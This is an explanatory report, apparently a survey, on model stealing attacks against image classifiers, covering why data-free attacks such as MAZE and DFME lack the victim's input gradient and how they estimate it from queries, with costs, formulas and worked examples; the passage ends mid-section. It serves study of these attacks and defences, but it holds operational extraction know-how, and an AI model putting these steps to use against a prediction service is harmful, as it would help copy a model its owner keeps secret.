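# Why the lack of victim gradients limits synthetic data in model stealing attacks

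## What is model stealing, and why would an attacker need synthetic data?

Model stealing, or model extraction, is an attack on a machine learning model that its owner keeps secret but lets other people use. The attacker sends the model inputs, records the outputs, and trains a second model to give the same outputs. Papers call the model under attack the victim, target or teacher, and the copy a substitute, clone, student or surrogate. This report uses "victim" and "substitute". The attack needs many inputs, and an attacker who has none that suit the victim must make synthetic ones. The best-known way to make good ones uses the victim's gradients, which a prediction service does not provide. Since about 2020, researchers have worked on how to do without them, mostly with small image classifiers.

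Some companies build image classifiers and charge customers a fraction of a cent to label each picture they upload. *Amazon Rekognition*, an AWS service that labels the contents of photographs, charges $0.0010 an image for the first million and $0.0008 for the next 1.5 million, according to its pricing page. At those rates, 50,000 queries cost $50 and 2.5 million cost $2,200. Building the classifier may have cost far more, in computing time and in collecting and labelling photographs. An attacker who can make a working copy from $50 of queries never has to pay for another, and can set up a cheaper rival.

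Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that model stealing works on commercial services. They built models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then extracted them as an outsider would. On Amazon's platform, they used 650 queries over 70 seconds to produce a copy that matched a digit classifier in all their tests. The classifier was a logistic regression, so each confidence score gave an equation in its unknown weights, and enough queries gave enough equations to solve for them. This method rarely works on a deep network with millions of weights, so attackers usually train a substitute on the victim's answers instead.

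An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can run any computation on them, while an attacker with black-box access sees only outputs. Tramèr and colleagues recorded that in 2016 BigML let users download models, while Amazon and Google offered only query access. A model's output may be a hard label, which names the most likely class ("dog"), or a soft label, which gives the probability of every class (dog 0.90, wolf 0.08, cat 0.02) and so also shows how close the victim came to a different answer. All but one of the five services in the 2016 comparison returned some form of confidence score. The attacker also has a query budget, the total number of inputs they may send, which is set by price and rate limits.

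An attacker can judge a substitute model by its accuracy or its fidelity. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the two. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the substitute classifies correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim, including the victim's mistakes. Accuracy can be enough for an attacker who wants to sell a rival service, but one who wants to use the copy to find inputs that fool the victim needs fidelity.

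A substitute can be more accurate than its victim without always matching the victim's predictions. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) attacked a victim with 93.61% accuracy and got a substitute with 96.67%, helped by pre-training on a large public image collection. Yet the substitute's fidelity was only 93.50%. It matched the victim on 98.44% of the images that the victim got right and on 21.13% of those that the victim got wrong.

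Some of this gap comes from random choices in training that the attacker cannot repeat. When Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the victim's exact training set, of small pictures of clothing, fidelity still stopped at about 93.4%. Substitutes that agree with the victim about equally well can also disagree with each other. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) stole a model that predicts from US census records whether a person earns over $50,000, then made thousands of slight variants of the substitute by switching off a few of its units at random. All the variants matched the victim closely overall, but some gave a different answer from the original substitute for 8 to 10% of the people. Researchers working on synthetic queries mostly ignore the distinction between accuracy and fidelity. They reported only accuracy for nearly all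 the earlier attacks with artificial data that Oliynyk and colleagues tabulate.

### Gradients and backpropagation

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient gives the direction of change. It lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight alone changes. For example, if raising a weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, its entry is 2. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. An input gradient instead holds the weights fixed and lists how the loss changes with each element of the input, such as each colour value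 of each pixel in a picture.

Backpropagation is the standard way to compute gradients. A network is a chain of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. By the chain rule of calculus, the rate of change of the whole chain is the product of the rates of its layers. Backpropagation runs the network forward once, stores what each layer produced, and then works from the loss back towards the input, multiplying the rates as it goes. One backward pass yields every entry of the gradient, whereas nudging each weight in turn and measuring the effect would take ten million runs per training step for a network with ten million weights. The backward pass needs each layer's weights and stored values, which are available to the model's owner but not to a customer who sees only outputs.

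### Where the queries come from

The most useful queries are images from the victim's own training set, or from the same source. An attacker may well have such images without their labels. Jagielski and colleagues tested this case with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They gave the attacker all 50,000 training images but only a few of the victim's outputs. With 250 queries, a substitute that also learned from the unlabelled images reached 87.98% accuracy, compared with 95.75% for the victim. A substitute trained only on the 250 queried images reached 53.35%. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, describes a variant in which the attacker has only a handful of training images and creates more by making imperceptible changes to them. Substitutes trained this way are much less accurate.

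Owners seldom publish their training data, so attackers usually use a public dataset instead. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the best-known example, an attack called Knockoff Nets. The attacker does not know the victim model's purpose or what its classes mean. The attacker sends the victim a subset of ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million photographs, and trains a substitute model on the probabilities the victim returns.

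The remaining option is to generate the inputs, but this takes many more queries. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, but attacks with generated images usually needed millions, or at least 100 for every image in the victim's training set.

Surveys now sort attacks partly along these lines. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, distinguish five families:

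- query-based attacks, which work from the model's inputs and outputs;
- data-driven attacks, which they classify by the data the attacker holds;
- side-channel attacks, which exploit leaks such as timing or power consumption;
- gradient-based attacks, which use gradients that the attacker has either obtained or estimated;
- attacks on particular kinds of data, such as text or graphs.

They divide the data-driven family into problem-domain attacks (data like the victim's), non-problem-domain attacks (other real data) and data-free attacks (no real data). The families overlap, and the survey lists MAZE as both data-free and gradient-based. MAZE, a 2020 attack, generates its own queries and estimates the gradient it needs to improve them. Oliynyk and colleagues found that some authors reserve "data-free" for attacks that use no real data at any stage, while others allow a generator that has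 already learned from real pictures. Here the term has the strict sense, meaning no real data from, or resembling, the victim's training set.

### When a stand-in fails

Attackers would not need to generate images if any large set of public photographs worked. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Data-Free Model Extraction* before proposing their own data-free attack. They trained one victim on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, a collection of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, and tried to steal each with several sets of images. The attacker could send at most 50,000 distinct images and received soft labels. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN all contain 32 by 32 pixel colour images. MNIST images are 28 by 28 and grey, so the researchers enlarged them and copied the grey values into all three colour channels.

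| Images sent to the victim | What they show | Substitute's accuracy, CIFAR-10 victim (95.5%) | Substitute's accuracy, SVHN victim (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 kinds of object, animal and plant | 93.5% | no figure |
| SVHN | House-number digits | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 37.2% | 89.5% |

Using CIFAR-100 lowered the attacker's accuracy by only two points against the CIFAR-10 victim, but CIFAR-100 is an unusually good stand-in. Both datasets are subsets of the same larger set of small photographs, so their images look alike even though their classes differ. The substitute got a third of its answers wrong with house numbers (SVHN) and nearly two thirds wrong with handwritten digits (MNIST), on a task where guessing would get 90% wrong. The SVHN and MNIST figures are each the best result from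 several training settings, and a real attacker would have no CIFAR-10 test set for choosing the best setting.

To check whether distance from the training data was lowering the substitute's accuracy, Truong and colleagues blended CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel with SVHN or MNIST images. Accuracy fell as the share of the SVHN or MNIST image rose.

Resemblance does not fully explain the results in the table, however. House-number images worked poorly for stealing a classifier of animals and vehicles, yet photographs of animals and vehicles stole the house-number classifier almost perfectly. Truong and colleagues attribute this to digit recognition being an easier task, which a network can learn from nearly any input. The variety of the queries probably matters too. In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues found similar evidence when they attacked CIFAR-10 victims with 45,000 queries and hard labels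 only. Stand-in images more complex than the originals worked better than simpler ones. Against the 93.61% victim, a substitute reached 95.29% with CIFAR-10 images and 89.43% with CINIC-10, a more difficult set with the same ten classes.

Researchers disagree about how often an attacker will lack a good substitute for the victim's training data. Truong and colleagues argue that the most valuable models are often those whose data is hardest to replace, because scarce data is what makes them valuable. Oliynyk and colleagues counter, in effect, that images are easy to get, and that an attacker with images from the right domain is both the most plausible threat and the least studied. Both claims can be true of different victims. Anyone can find images online to query a classifier of everyday objects. Suitable images may be much harder to find for a model trained on a hospital's scans or a factory's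 photographs of faulty parts, which makes the case for synthetic queries much stronger.

### Why the generator has to keep improving

An attacker with no suitable images has to choose from an enormous number of possible ones. A 32 by 32 colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. Truong and colleagues trained a substitute using such noise, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.0%, no better than random guessing.

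A generator, which is a network that turns a short list of random numbers into an image, makes the search manageable. Changing its weights changes the whole range of images it can produce. The attacker could fix the generator at the start, produce a set of images and send them all to the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues did roughly this with an off-the-shelf image model. A substitute trained on their 45,000 images reached 77.10% accuracy, compared with 95.29% for one trained on real CIFAR-10 images with the same victim and query budget.

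A fixed set of images also wastes queries. The substitute learns little from an image on which it already agrees with the victim. When the two disagree, training on the victim's answer can correct the substitute's error, but after that the image has little more to teach, and the attacker needs to find another disagreement. The useful inputs therefore change each time the substitute improves. Truong and colleagues contrast this with ordinary image generators, which learn to imitate a fixed collection of pictures.

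The attacker therefore alternates between training the substitute to reduce its disagreement with the victim and training the generator to produce images that increase it. To train the generator, the attacker needs the input gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the disagreement. That disagreement depends on the victim's output as well as the substitute's.

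## Why can the attacker train the copy but not the generator?

The victim's answers are enough to train the substitute, but not to train the generator. The difference follows from the objective of the attack, which Truong and colleagues write as

min over S, max over G, of E[L(V(G(z)), S(G(z)))]

V is the victim, S is the substitute, and G is the generator, which turns random numbers z into an image G(z). L is the disagreement loss, which measures how far apart the outputs of V and S are on that image, and E is the average over many draws of z. Training S lowers this average and training G raises it, while V never changes.

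This setup comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. Truong and colleagues point out that V and S together play the discriminator's role here. The formula does not reward images for looking real.

*Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2019) argues for seeking out the images on which V and S disagree most, instead of sampling images evenly. The disagreement on images where V and S disagree more than usual is an upper bound on their average disagreement over all possible images, so training S on those images lowers that bound. The bound holds only while G keeps finding such images, so the method depends on being able to update G.

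### The two updates

Truong and colleagues alternate one update of the generator with five of the substitute, using 256 images per update. The chain rule gives the gradient that each update needs. To keep the formulas short, suppose the victim and the substitute each return a single score. Let x be the generated image, v = V(x) the victim's score, s = S(x) the substitute's score, w the substitute's weights and g the generator's weights.

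For the substitute:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂s × ∂s/∂w

The attacker can calculate the first factor because they chose the loss and have both scores. If L = |v − s|, the first factor is +1 when the substitute's score is too high and −1 when it is too low. The second factor comes from backpropagation through the substitute, which the attacker owns. The gradient has no term for changes in v because changing the substitute's weights doesn't affect the victim. The victim's score serves as a fixed label, so the update is the same however that score was produced.

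For the generator:

∂L/∂g = ∂L/∂x × ∂x/∂g

The generator's weights affect the loss only through the image. The attacker owns the generator too, so backpropagation gives ∂x/∂g, which is how each pixel depends on the generator's weights. The other factor, ∂L/∂x, is the input gradient of the disagreement. The image goes into both models, so this gradient has two terms:

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂v × ∂v/∂x + ∂L/∂s × ∂s/∂x

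The attacker can compute three of these four quantities. The fourth, ∂v/∂x, measures how the victim's score changes with each pixel, and computing it by backpropagating through the victim requires the victim's weights. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) gives this derivation and shows that an attacker who has ∂L/∂x can train the generator. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) had already split the gradient in the same way and found the same factor missing.

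With ten classes, there are ten such pairs of terms, which the attacker adds up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the victim has 30,720 rates of change at each image. The attacker needs only their sum over the classes, weighted by the known factors ∂L/∂v. That sum is a set of 3,072 numbers, which someone with the victim's weights could compute in one backward pass.

### A two-variable example

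It may seem that the attacker could simply use the half of the gradient that is available. A small example shows what can happen. Take an "image" with only two pixels, a and b, and let

V = 3a + b, S = a + b, L = |V − S|

At the point (1, 1), the victim's score is 4, the substitute's is 2 and the disagreement is 2. The victim's term in the input gradient is (3, 1), because V rises by 3 for each unit of a and by 1 for each unit of b. The substitute's term is (−1, −1), because raising S reduces the disagreement. The true gradient is their sum, (2, 0), so a step along it increases a and leaves b unchanged. Without the victim's term, only (−1, −1) is left, and a step along it decreases both. The table shows the result of a step of 0.5 times each gradient.

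| | Point (a, b) | V | S | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Step along the true gradient | (2, 1) | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Step without the victim's term | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A step along the partial gradient halves the disagreement, whereas a step along the true gradient would double it. The partial gradient leaves out the victim's term, which amounts to assuming that the victim's score, V, will stay at 4. If it did, lowering the copy's score, S, from 2 to 1 would widen the gap from 2 to 3. But the same step also lowers V from 4 to 2, so the gap shrinks to 1. The generator would be learning to make images on which the two models agree.

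This mistake is easy to make because deep-learning libraries don't raise an error. They compute gradients from a record of every operation, and a score that arrives over the internet has no such record, so the library treats it as a constant and leaves its term out of the gradient.

The partial gradient works when V changes more slowly than S along the step, and in particular when V is nearly flat. The attacker cannot count on this, because a good copy tends to rise and fall where the victim does. As S improves, the two terms come closer to cancelling, so the true gradient is a small difference between two large quantities, and removing one of them leaves mostly error. Early in training, the problem is that S starts with random weights, so its term contains almost no information about where the two models disagree. For that reason, Fang and colleagues call the original model's gradient "indispensable"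 at this stage.

An experiment by Truong and colleagues shows how much the direction matters. They estimated the input gradient from the victim's outputs by forward differences, nudging an image in random directions and measuring the change in the loss. With one direction per image, the estimate was very crude, but it always pointed in a direction that increased disagreement, and the substitute reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they reversed the estimate at random half the time, accuracy never passed 20%. Randomly reversing the gradient is not the same as leaving out a term, but the result shows that a generator needs at least a roughly correct direction.

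### The victim's input gradient is not its weight gradient

Miura and colleagues warn against confusing the input gradient, which the generator needs, with the gradient with respect to a model's weights. The victim's weight gradient would show how to retrain the victim, which the attacker has no reason to do.

In the example above, the victim's weights are 3 and 1. The gradient of V with respect to those weights at the point (1, 1) is (1, 1), which is the input that the attacker sent. The gradient with respect to the input is (3, 1), which is the secret weights. A deep network's input gradients do not directly reveal its weights, but the example shows why a service can reveal a lot about its model by returning them. Some services do return them, in the form of explanations that mark which pixels mattered most.

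The first data-free attacks estimated the victim's missing gradient, but this took so many queries that later attacks used the attacker's own models in place of the victim (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025, *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*).

### Where the method came from

The generator game was designed for knowledge distillation, not model stealing. In distillation, an engineer trains a small network (the student) to match the outputs of a large one (the teacher), usually so that the student can run on a phone or another device with limited computing power. The engineer normally has the teacher's weights but may not have its training data. *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching* (Micaelli and Storkey, 2019) lists reasons why this data may be unavailable, including privacy, as with the four million confidential user photographs behind Facebook's DeepFace, and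 size, as with Google's JFT collection of 300 million images.

Their method, adversarial belief matching, is the game described above with the teacher open to inspection. Each round has the following steps:

1. Draw random numbers and turn them into a batch of images with the generator.
2. Run the images through the teacher and the student and compute the disagreement.
3. Backpropagate through both networks to the images, then through the generator, and update the generator once to increase the disagreement.
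4. Hold the images fixed and update the student ten times to reduce it.

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It multiplies the teacher's probability for each class by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, then sums over the classes.

Micaelli and Storkey first demonstrated the method on a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs and three classes, moving the points directly instead of using a generator. The points travelled along the teacher's decision boundaries, the lines where its answer changes from one class to another, because a student is most likely to be wrong there. Once the student had learned a stretch of boundary, some points left it and moved to separate pockets elsewhere. Each move depended on knowing how the teacher's output changed around the point.

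On CIFAR-10, the student reached 83.69% accuracy without any real images. The teacher reached 94.73%, and the same student network reached 91.04% when trained on the full labelled dataset. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, the student reached 94.06%, compared with 95.88% for distillation using all 73,000 training images. The generated images began as coarse textures and soon became fine patterns that mean little to a person.

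Micaelli and Storkey also found a probable reason why random noise teaches a substitute so little about CIFAR-10. They fed 1,000 noise images to each of five networks trained on that dataset, and the networks labelled most of them as birds or frogs. Decision boundaries seem to be sparse far from real pictures, so an attacker sending noise would mostly see two of the ten classes. A generator with a reliable gradient can move towards images where the victim's answers vary.

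Micaelli and Storkey added a second term to the student's loss that matches the student's attention maps to the teacher's. An attention map summarizes where in the image a layer responds most strongly. Computing the teacher's maps requires its intermediate activations, the values that each layer passes to the next. Without this term, accuracy fell by about two points on average across six pairs of networks, so most of the result does not depend on it.

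*ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly lists adversarial belief matching among the black-box methods. The method updates its generator by backpropagating through the teacher, even though it does not build its images from the teacher's stored weights the way some other methods do. Kariyappa and colleagues explain that it therefore cannot run against a prediction service, and that the attacker cannot get the attention maps there either.

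### What else the weights reveal

White-box access can also reveal what the training data was like. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the values inside the network on a steady scale. During training, such a layer normalises each channel (one of the feature maps that a layer computes) by subtracting its mean over the current batch of images and dividing by its standard deviation. The layer also keeps running averages of these means and variances to use after training, when images may arrive one at a time, and anyone who has the model file can read them.

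Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used them to make training images in a method called DeepInversion. It needs no generator. It starts from random noise, picks a class for each image, and changes the pixels step by step to lower a loss with three parts. The first is low when the teacher assigns the image to the chosen class. The second discourages very jagged or extreme pixel values. The third compares the new images with the stored averages:

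R = Σ ‖μ(x) − μ*‖ + Σ ‖σ²(x) − σ²*‖

The sums run over the network's layers. μ(x) and σ²(x) are the channel means and variances that a batch of new images produces in a layer, and μ* and σ²* are the averages stored there. R is small when the new images produce roughly the same means and variances in every layer as the training images did. A variant, Adaptive DeepInversion, adds a fourth part that rewards disagreement between teacher and student.

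Yin and colleagues added the parts one at a time on CIFAR-10 and trained a student on the resulting images.

| What the images were optimised for | Student's accuracy, ResNet-34 teacher (95.42%) | Student's accuracy, VGG-11 teacher (92.34%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen class only | 13.61% | 13.45% |
| + smoother pixels | 29.98% | 39.67% |
| + stored batch-normalisation averages | 91.43% | 83.82% |
| + disagreement with the student | 93.26% | 90.36% |

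The student was a ResNet-18 in both columns. Every row used exact gradients from the teacher, yet the training set in the first row was nearly worthless. The gradients moved the pixels efficiently towards a poor goal, since the teacher can classify an image as a horse even when it has almost nothing in common with a photograph of one. Using the stored averages then added 61 points with one teacher and 44 with the other.

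Adversarial belief matching passed 80% without those averages, though it used different networks. It probably beat the first row because of its objective. Searching for disagreement produces images that suit the student's current errors better than searching for a confident answer does. An exact gradient is therefore not enough by itself, and the stored averages are not essential if the objective is suitable. The averages still help a great deal, and they may matter more on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Yin and colleagues made 140,000 images from a teacher with 77.26% accuracy and used them to train a fresh copy of the same network to 73.8%.

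Other methods use the teacher's weights directly. Mukherjee and colleagues describe one that compares the final-layer weights of each pair of classes. If the weights for "cat" and "dog" point in similar directions, the teacher probably treats the two classes as similar. The method generates soft labels that reflect these similarities, then searches for images that would make the teacher output them.

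A person who holds the teacher can also run it as often as they like. DeepInversion took 2,000 gradient steps for each batch of CIFAR-10 images, and every step ran every image in the batch through the teacher. At that rate, 50,000 images take 100 million runs. The engineer needs only computing time for these runs, but an attacker would have to make each one as a query, and would need extra queries to estimate the gradients. *CaBaGe* (2024), a paper on model stealing, similarly contrasts distillation research, which focuses on the size of the student and the cost of training it, with extraction research, which focuses on the number of queries.

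Black-box access therefore takes away the input gradient, the intermediate activations, the stored averages, the weights and the free runs. Queries cannot recover the stored averages, because networks with different averages can give the same outputs. For example, if all the weights and biases feeding a batch-normalisation layer are doubled, its stored means doubled and its stored variances quadrupled, the normalisation cancels the change and the network's outputs stay practically the same. But the input gradient depends only on how the outputs change with the input, so an attacker can estimate it by changing an input slightly, querying the victim again and comparing the outputs.

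## How can the missing gradient be estimated from outputs?

The most direct way to measure the missing gradient is to change one colour value of one pixel, query the victim again and see how much the disagreement changes. Dividing the change in disagreement by the change in the colour value gives one entry of the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the whole gradient takes 3,073 queries, including one for the unchanged image.

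Zeroth-order estimation means estimating a function's gradient from its values alone. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) dates the idea to the 1950s. Researchers had already used it to find adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. One such attack, ZOO, nudges each value in the image both up and down, so a full gradient for a 299 by 299 colour image takes 536,406 queries, according to *GenAttack* (2018). Finding an adversarial example involves following the gradient for one image, whereas training a generator requires a new gradient for every image in every batch.

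### Forward differences

The first data-free attacks used a cheaper method called forward differences, which nudges all the pixel values at once in a random direction. It has the following steps:

1. Query the victim with a generated image x, run the substitute on it and compute the disagreement L(x).
2. Draw a random direction u. This is a list of d numbers, one for each value in the image, scaled so that its length is 1.
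3. Add a small multiple of u to the image to get x + εu.
4. Query the victim with the nudged image, run the substitute on it and compute L(x + εu).
5. Divide the change in L by ε. This gives the slope of the disagreement in the direction u.
6. Multiply u by that slope and by d.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for m directions and average the results.

As a formula, the estimate is

(1/m) Σ d · [L(x + εu) − L(x)] / ε · u

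where the sum runs over the m random directions.

In the two-pixel example, V = 3a + b, S = a + b, and the true gradient of the disagreement at (1, 1) is (2, 0). If the attacker draws u = (0.6, 0.8) and uses ε = 0.001, the nudged image is (1.0006, 1.0008), where V is 4.0026 and S is 2.0014. The disagreement has risen from 2 to 2.0012, so the slope along u is 1.2. Multiplying this slope by d = 2 and by u gives an estimated gradient of (1.44, 1.92).

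This is a poor estimate of (2, 0), since its larger entry is for the pixel that doesn't matter. But a step of 0.5 times the estimate leads to (1.72, 1.96), where the disagreement is 3.44. The same step along the true gradient raised it to 4, and leaving out the victim's term reduced it to 1. The opposite direction, (−0.6, −0.8), would have given the same estimate, because the slope would have been −1.2 and the two minus signs would have cancelled. With a small enough nudge, a single-direction estimate therefore never points in a direction that reduces the disagreement.

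A second direction, (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to the first. Its slope is 1.6, which gives an estimate of (2.56, −1.92), and the average of the two estimates is exactly (2, 0). The factor d is needed because each slope measures only the part of the gradient along its direction, and the formula averages these parts when they should be added. With two perpendicular directions, averaging halves the sum and multiplying by d = 2 restores it. With fewer directions than pixel values, the factor makes the estimate correct on average over many random draws, although any single estimate may be far off.

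Liu and colleagues explain that a smaller nudge, ε, gives a more accurate slope until the change in the function becomes too small to distinguish from noise in the system. For example, if a service rounds its probabilities, a very small nudge may not change them at all.

The attacker could estimate only the victim's term and compute the substitute's term exactly. The two main early attacks instead estimate the gradient of the whole disagreement. This is probably better because the typical error is proportional to the length of the gradient being estimated, and the whole gradient is much shorter than the victim's term once the substitute is good.

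### Why attackers estimate at the image

The attacker wants to update the generator's weights, but a generator can have millions of them, and gradient estimates get worse as the number of values being nudged grows. MAZE, an attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, avoids this problem by estimating the gradient at the image, which has only 3,072 values for CIFAR-10. DFME (data-free model extraction), an attack by Truong and colleagues, does the same.

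The attacker needs to estimate only the input gradient, because it can compute every other part of the generator's update. In code, the attacker passes the estimate to the deep-learning library as if it had come from the victim, and the library backpropagates it from the image to the generator's weights.

Both attacks use pixel values between −1 and 1, so nudging an image directly could push a value outside that range and make the query invalid. Both instead apply the nudge just before the generator's last operation, a hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number into that range, so the victim always receives a valid image.

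### MAZE and DFME

The two attacks have nearly the same structure. In each iteration, both update the generator once and the substitute five times on new images. The table shows their main settings.

| | MAZE | DFME |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement loss | KL divergence between probabilities | ℓ1 distance between logits |
| Images per update | 128 | 256 |
| Random directions per image (m) | 10 | 1 |
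| Size of nudge (ε) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Substitute updates on new images | 5 | 5 |
| Substitute updates on stored images | 10 | None |
| Queries per iteration | 2,048 | 1,792 |

The updates on stored images are called experience replay. MAZE keeps the images it has used to train the substitute, along with the victim's outputs, and trains on them again without new queries. Kariyappa and colleagues added replay because training on new examples tends to make a network less accurate on old ones, and because replay makes the generator less likely to produce the same kinds of images again. Replay raised the substitute's accuracy by 7.3% on average.

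### What the estimates cost

For each image in a batch, an iteration uses

N_G(m + 1) + N_C

queries, where N_G is the number of generator updates and N_C is the number of substitute updates. A generator update takes m + 1 queries because the attacker needs the victim's answer for the original image as well as for the m nudged ones. A substitute update takes one. With N_G = 1 and N_C = 5, the total is 7 queries when m = 1 and 16 when m = 10. Multiplying by the batch size gives the totals in the table.

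Estimating the gradient along more directions leaves less of the query budget for training the substitute. Truong and colleagues calculate that the substitute's share is about 71% with one direction (m = 1) and 31% with ten (m = 10). MAZE does not store the victim's answers to the generator's queries for replay, so the substitute never trains on them. Most would add little anyway, since the nudged images are almost identical.

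An attacker who knew the true gradient would still need one query per image to update the generator, for a total of 6. On this basis, Miura and colleagues found that an iteration with true gradients would take 6/7 as many queries as DFME and 3/8 as many as MAZE. DFME therefore uses only one query in seven to make up for the missing gradient. The larger problem may be that the generator improves more slowly with such a rough estimate, which the query count does not measure.

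Measuring every pixel value separately would take far more queries. With 256 images, one generator update would need 256 × 3,073 = 786,688 queries. Truong and colleagues used a budget of 20 million queries for CIFAR-10, which would run out after about 25 such updates. With one random direction per image, the same budget allows about 11,000 generator updates, each with five substitute updates.

Even the cheaper attack is expensive in practice. At the Amazon prices quoted earlier, 20 million queries would cost about $16,000 if the lower price applied to every query after the first million. *DiMEx* (2026), which proposes a newer attack, assumes that an attacker can typically send fewer than 100,000 queries, enough for at most 55 iterations of DFME. According to *DiMEx*, the main weakness of DFME is its "cold start", when the generator produces little more than noise and the attack wastes many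 queries.

### How far off is the estimate?

One way to judge an estimate is by the cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two-pixel example it was 0.6, but it is much lower for real images.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a few random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to one another. The estimate is then roughly the part of the true gradient that lies along those m directions, scaled up. Since the directions are random, they capture a fraction m/d of the gradient's squared length on average. The cosine is the length of the captured part divided by the length of the whole gradient, so it is typically about

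√(m/d)

| Directions per image (m) | Typical cosine, 32 × 32 colour image (d = 3,072) | Typical cosine, 224 × 224 colour image (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.0082 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.026 |
| 490 | 0.40 | 0.057 |

A cosine of 0.018 corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees, so DFME's estimate for a single image is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. The estimate is also much too long. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) proves that the squared length of a single-direction estimate is, on average, of the order of d times that of the true gradient, where d is the number of input dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, which makes the estimate roughly 55 times too long.

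One reason a generator can still learn from these estimates is that the sideways errors are random and partly cancel, while the uphill parts add up. DFME combines estimates from 256 images in each generator update. If all the images needed the same change to the generator's weights, averaging would improve the ratio of useful movement to error by a factor of 16, the square root of 256. The real gain is smaller because different images need different changes. Errors also cancel to some extent over thousands of updates, although the substitute, and with it the generator's target, changes in the meantime.

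Some errors also do no harm. In the two-pixel example, the estimate moved b by almost as much as a, but b has no effect on the disagreement. The 2023 paper makes a similar point about zeroth-order methods in general. It relates their difficulty to an "effective dimension", which can be much smaller than the number of values if the function is sensitive to only a few combinations of them. The cosine therefore makes the problem look worse than it is for some victims, and d alone is not enough to predict an attack's accuracy.

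The MAZE results support this. Kariyappa and colleagues say that the number of queries needed seems to grow with both input size and task difficulty. MAZE needed about 5 million queries to reach 95% of the victim's accuracy on SVHN and 30 million on CIFAR-10. Images in the two datasets are the same size, so size cannot explain the sixfold difference. With 5 million queries, MAZE also did worse on FashionMNIST, whose greyscale images have 784 values, than on SVHN, whose images have 3,072. Image size was therefore not the deciding factor, although the victims also had different architectures.

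### Larger images

Image size could still become a serious obstacle for ordinary photographs. A 224 by 224 colour image, a common input size for image classifiers, has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker would need 49 directions per image to match DFME's cosine on CIFAR-10 and 490 to match MAZE's. Measuring every value separately for one generator update, with a batch of 256 images, would take 38.5 million queries, more than DFME's whole budget for CIFAR-10.

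*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for adversarial examples when the victim returns only a label. It proves a formula like the one above, with an extra factor between 0.64 and 1. For a 224 by 224 image and 100 directions, the formula gives a cosine of only about 0.02.

Li and colleagues improved on this by choosing directions from a subspace with fewer dimensions. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar entries in the gradient, so an attacker can draw a small random pattern and enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image. They found that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions could contain a component of the gradient half as long as the full gradient. By their formula, this doubles the cosine between the estimated and true gradients for the same number of queries. MAZE and DFME draw their directions from the full space. A smaller subspace might help them too,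 but Li and colleagues tested real photographs, and the gradients at a generator's strange images may be less smooth.

Neither Kariyappa and colleagues nor Truong and colleagues tested images larger than 32 by 32. In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues still called it an open question whether data-free attacks with such high query counts scale to complex, high-resolution data.

### Which loss should the generator increase?

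A good estimate is of little use if the gradient itself is close to zero. This can happen as the substitute improves, depending on how the attacker measures disagreement.

MAZE uses the KL divergence, the measure that Micaelli and Storkey used for distillation. DFME compares logits, which are the raw scores that a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. Its loss is the ℓ1 distance,

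L = Σ |vᵢ − sᵢ|

where vᵢ and sᵢ are the victim's and the substitute's logits for class i.

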